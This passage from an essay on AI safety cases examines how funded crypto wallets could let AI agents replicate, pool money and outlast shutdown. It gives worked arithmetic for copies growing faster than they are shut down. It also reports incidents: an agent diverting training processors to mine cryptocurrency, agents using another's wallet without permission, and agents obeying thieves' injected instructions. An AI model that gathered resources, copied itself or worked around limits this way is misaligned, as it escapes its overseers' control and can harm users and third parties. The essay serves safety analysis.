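Qu and colleagues' condition for the second level is

expected income ≥ costs of the model + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

An agent with a grant doesn't have to meet this condition until the money runs out. If it costs 24 dollars a day to run and earns 4, a grant of 2,000 dollars keeps it going for

2,000 ÷ (24 − 4) = 100 days

An AI agent may cost little to run. Qu and colleagues cite a system that costs about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that price, the $40,000 from Lobstar Wilde's tokens would pay to run one agent for more than four and a half years.

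The money could also pay for copies. According to Qu and colleagues, a group of copies survives if it starts new ones faster than others can shut them down. If an agent started five copies a day and server companies shut down three, the group would grow by two a day. At a dollar an hour per copy, 40,000 dollars would last about 40 days, by which time 80 copies would be running. That wouldn't make the agent unstoppable, but it would have over a month to find another source of income, assuming it could make copies at all.

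Agents that run on the same model could together hold much more money than any one of them. Suppose 10,000 people each give an agent 200 dollars in stablecoins, and all the agents use the same model. No single wallet would look dangerous, but the total would be 2 million dollars. Even with a limit of 50 dollars a day on each wallet, the agents could spend 500,000 dollars a day and empty the wallets in four days.

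This matters only if the agents spend the money on the same thing. DX Terminal Pro's agents rushed into the same coin, which is some evidence that they might, but buying a popular coin is much easier than carrying out a secret plan. The agents would have to arrive at the same plan separately or coordinate without their users noticing. They could pool the money quite easily, since Qu and colleagues describe copies that share a single wallet.

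People are also removing the approvals that would interrupt such a plan. AISI classified more than 1,000 publicly listed finance tools for AI agents. Among those published between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share let an agent take actions such as transferring assets, instead of just reading data. AISI didn't check that the tools worked as described. The wallet products of 2026 also require fewer approvals, because people don't want to approve each one-cent payment by hand.

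Sealed keys also remove the creator's control. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents have their own wallets, issue tokens to pay their running costs, and create successors. Researchers who studied it found that some agents survived, others died out, and agents exploited quirks in the platform's rules.

Finally, funders haven't waited for agents to become reliable. Pash told Lobstar Wilde to make no mistakes, apparently as a joke about a model he expected to make them, and the agent's blunder attracted traders. Most of these people were probably gambling or having fun, and would be more careful with larger sums. But a safety case can't assume that people will give money only to agents that have proved reliable.

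### Has an agent spent its money on a goal of its own?

There is no well-documented case of an agent spending money from its creator on a goal of its own, against the creator's wishes. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that this has never happened, because the ledger doesn't show why a payment was made, few projects publish reliable logs, and an owner might blame such a payment on a bug.

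The documented losses have explanations other than an AI pursuing its own aims. Marino and Juels distinguish harm caused by error, by human misuse, and by misalignment, where an AI system's aims differ from those people intended. Lobstar Wilde's gift was an error, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) also classes it as a malfunction. AIXBT and Grok's wallet lost money because the agents were insecure and mistook thieves' false instructions for their owners' orders.

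Cobo's agent and the OpenAI model that used somebody else's wallet are harder cases. Working around an obstacle without permission is a mild form of misalignment, but neither seems to have had a purpose for the money beyond its assigned task.

The closest case is the Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency, although its developers hadn't given it a wallet. *Let It Flow* (2025), the researchers' own paper, reports that they first learned of the problem from security monitoring, not from the training results. The agent had diverted processors meant for its training. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training the agent by trial and error to use tools. The agent tried to obtain something valuable without being prompted, but this doesn't show that it had a use for the coins. An agent that tries many commands during training could run mining software without any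 further plan.

Marino and Juels give two reasons to expect clearer cases. Money helps with almost any goal, so an agent that plans well may seek it whatever its aim. Crypto also offers shortcuts. In their example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. The operator set the goal, but the victims are harmed just as much as if the agent had chosen it. A test that looked only for agents with secret goals would miss this case.

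AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that even a perfect score on its tests wouldn't mean a model would try to copy itself unprompted. A wallet mainly affects what a model can do, not what it would try to do. But AISI's account of RepliBench suggests that limited abilities, more than motives, may keep models from escaping human control. If so, removing one of those limits matters more than the absence of bad behaviour so far suggests.

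### What a developer could argue instead

A developer whose model might control a funded wallet can't honestly claim that the model has no money. The developer could instead claim that limits keep the model from spending enough to cause a catastrophe. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, this is a control argument, and the developer would need different evidence to show that the limits work even if the model tries to get around them.

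But AI developers mostly don't set these limits. A user may choose Coinbase's spending caps or put an unrestricted key on a server. For control arguments, Clymer and colleagues also assume that nobody outside the company can copy the model, which is untrue of models anyone can download, such as the Qwen model DX Terminal Pro used.

Marino and Juels propose treating access to crypto as a dangerous capability in itself, like the ability to carry out cyberattacks. They reason that getting crypto is almost the same as getting resources because it is so easy to exchange for goods and services. But creating an empty wallet is free, so testing whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet, which they mention as part of existing evaluations, shows little about how much it could spend. Access also depends on what a user connects to the model, so it would make more sense to treat it as part of the model's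 deployment setting. Clymer and colleagues already ask developers to justify their assumptions about that setting and auditors to keep checking that they hold.

Nobody has published the figures needed to add up agents' balances by model. The study by Yu and colleagues gives the treasuries' values but not the model behind each agent. Companies that run models on their own servers could estimate their totals from the prompts they receive, without reading the ledger, because an ElizaOS agent's prompt includes its wallet balance. Users might object to the monitoring, and the count would miss agents running downloaded models.

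Researchers could also measure what agents do with spare money. They could give each of many copies of an agent a wallet holding far more than its task required, give no instructions about the surplus, and record where it went. The sums could be small, and the wallets could be on a test network. Qu and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure an agent's income and costs together, which would show how long a grant would last. Neither experiment would reveal how much money an AI would need to cause a catastrophe, and without that figure a developer can't say how far below it its agents are.
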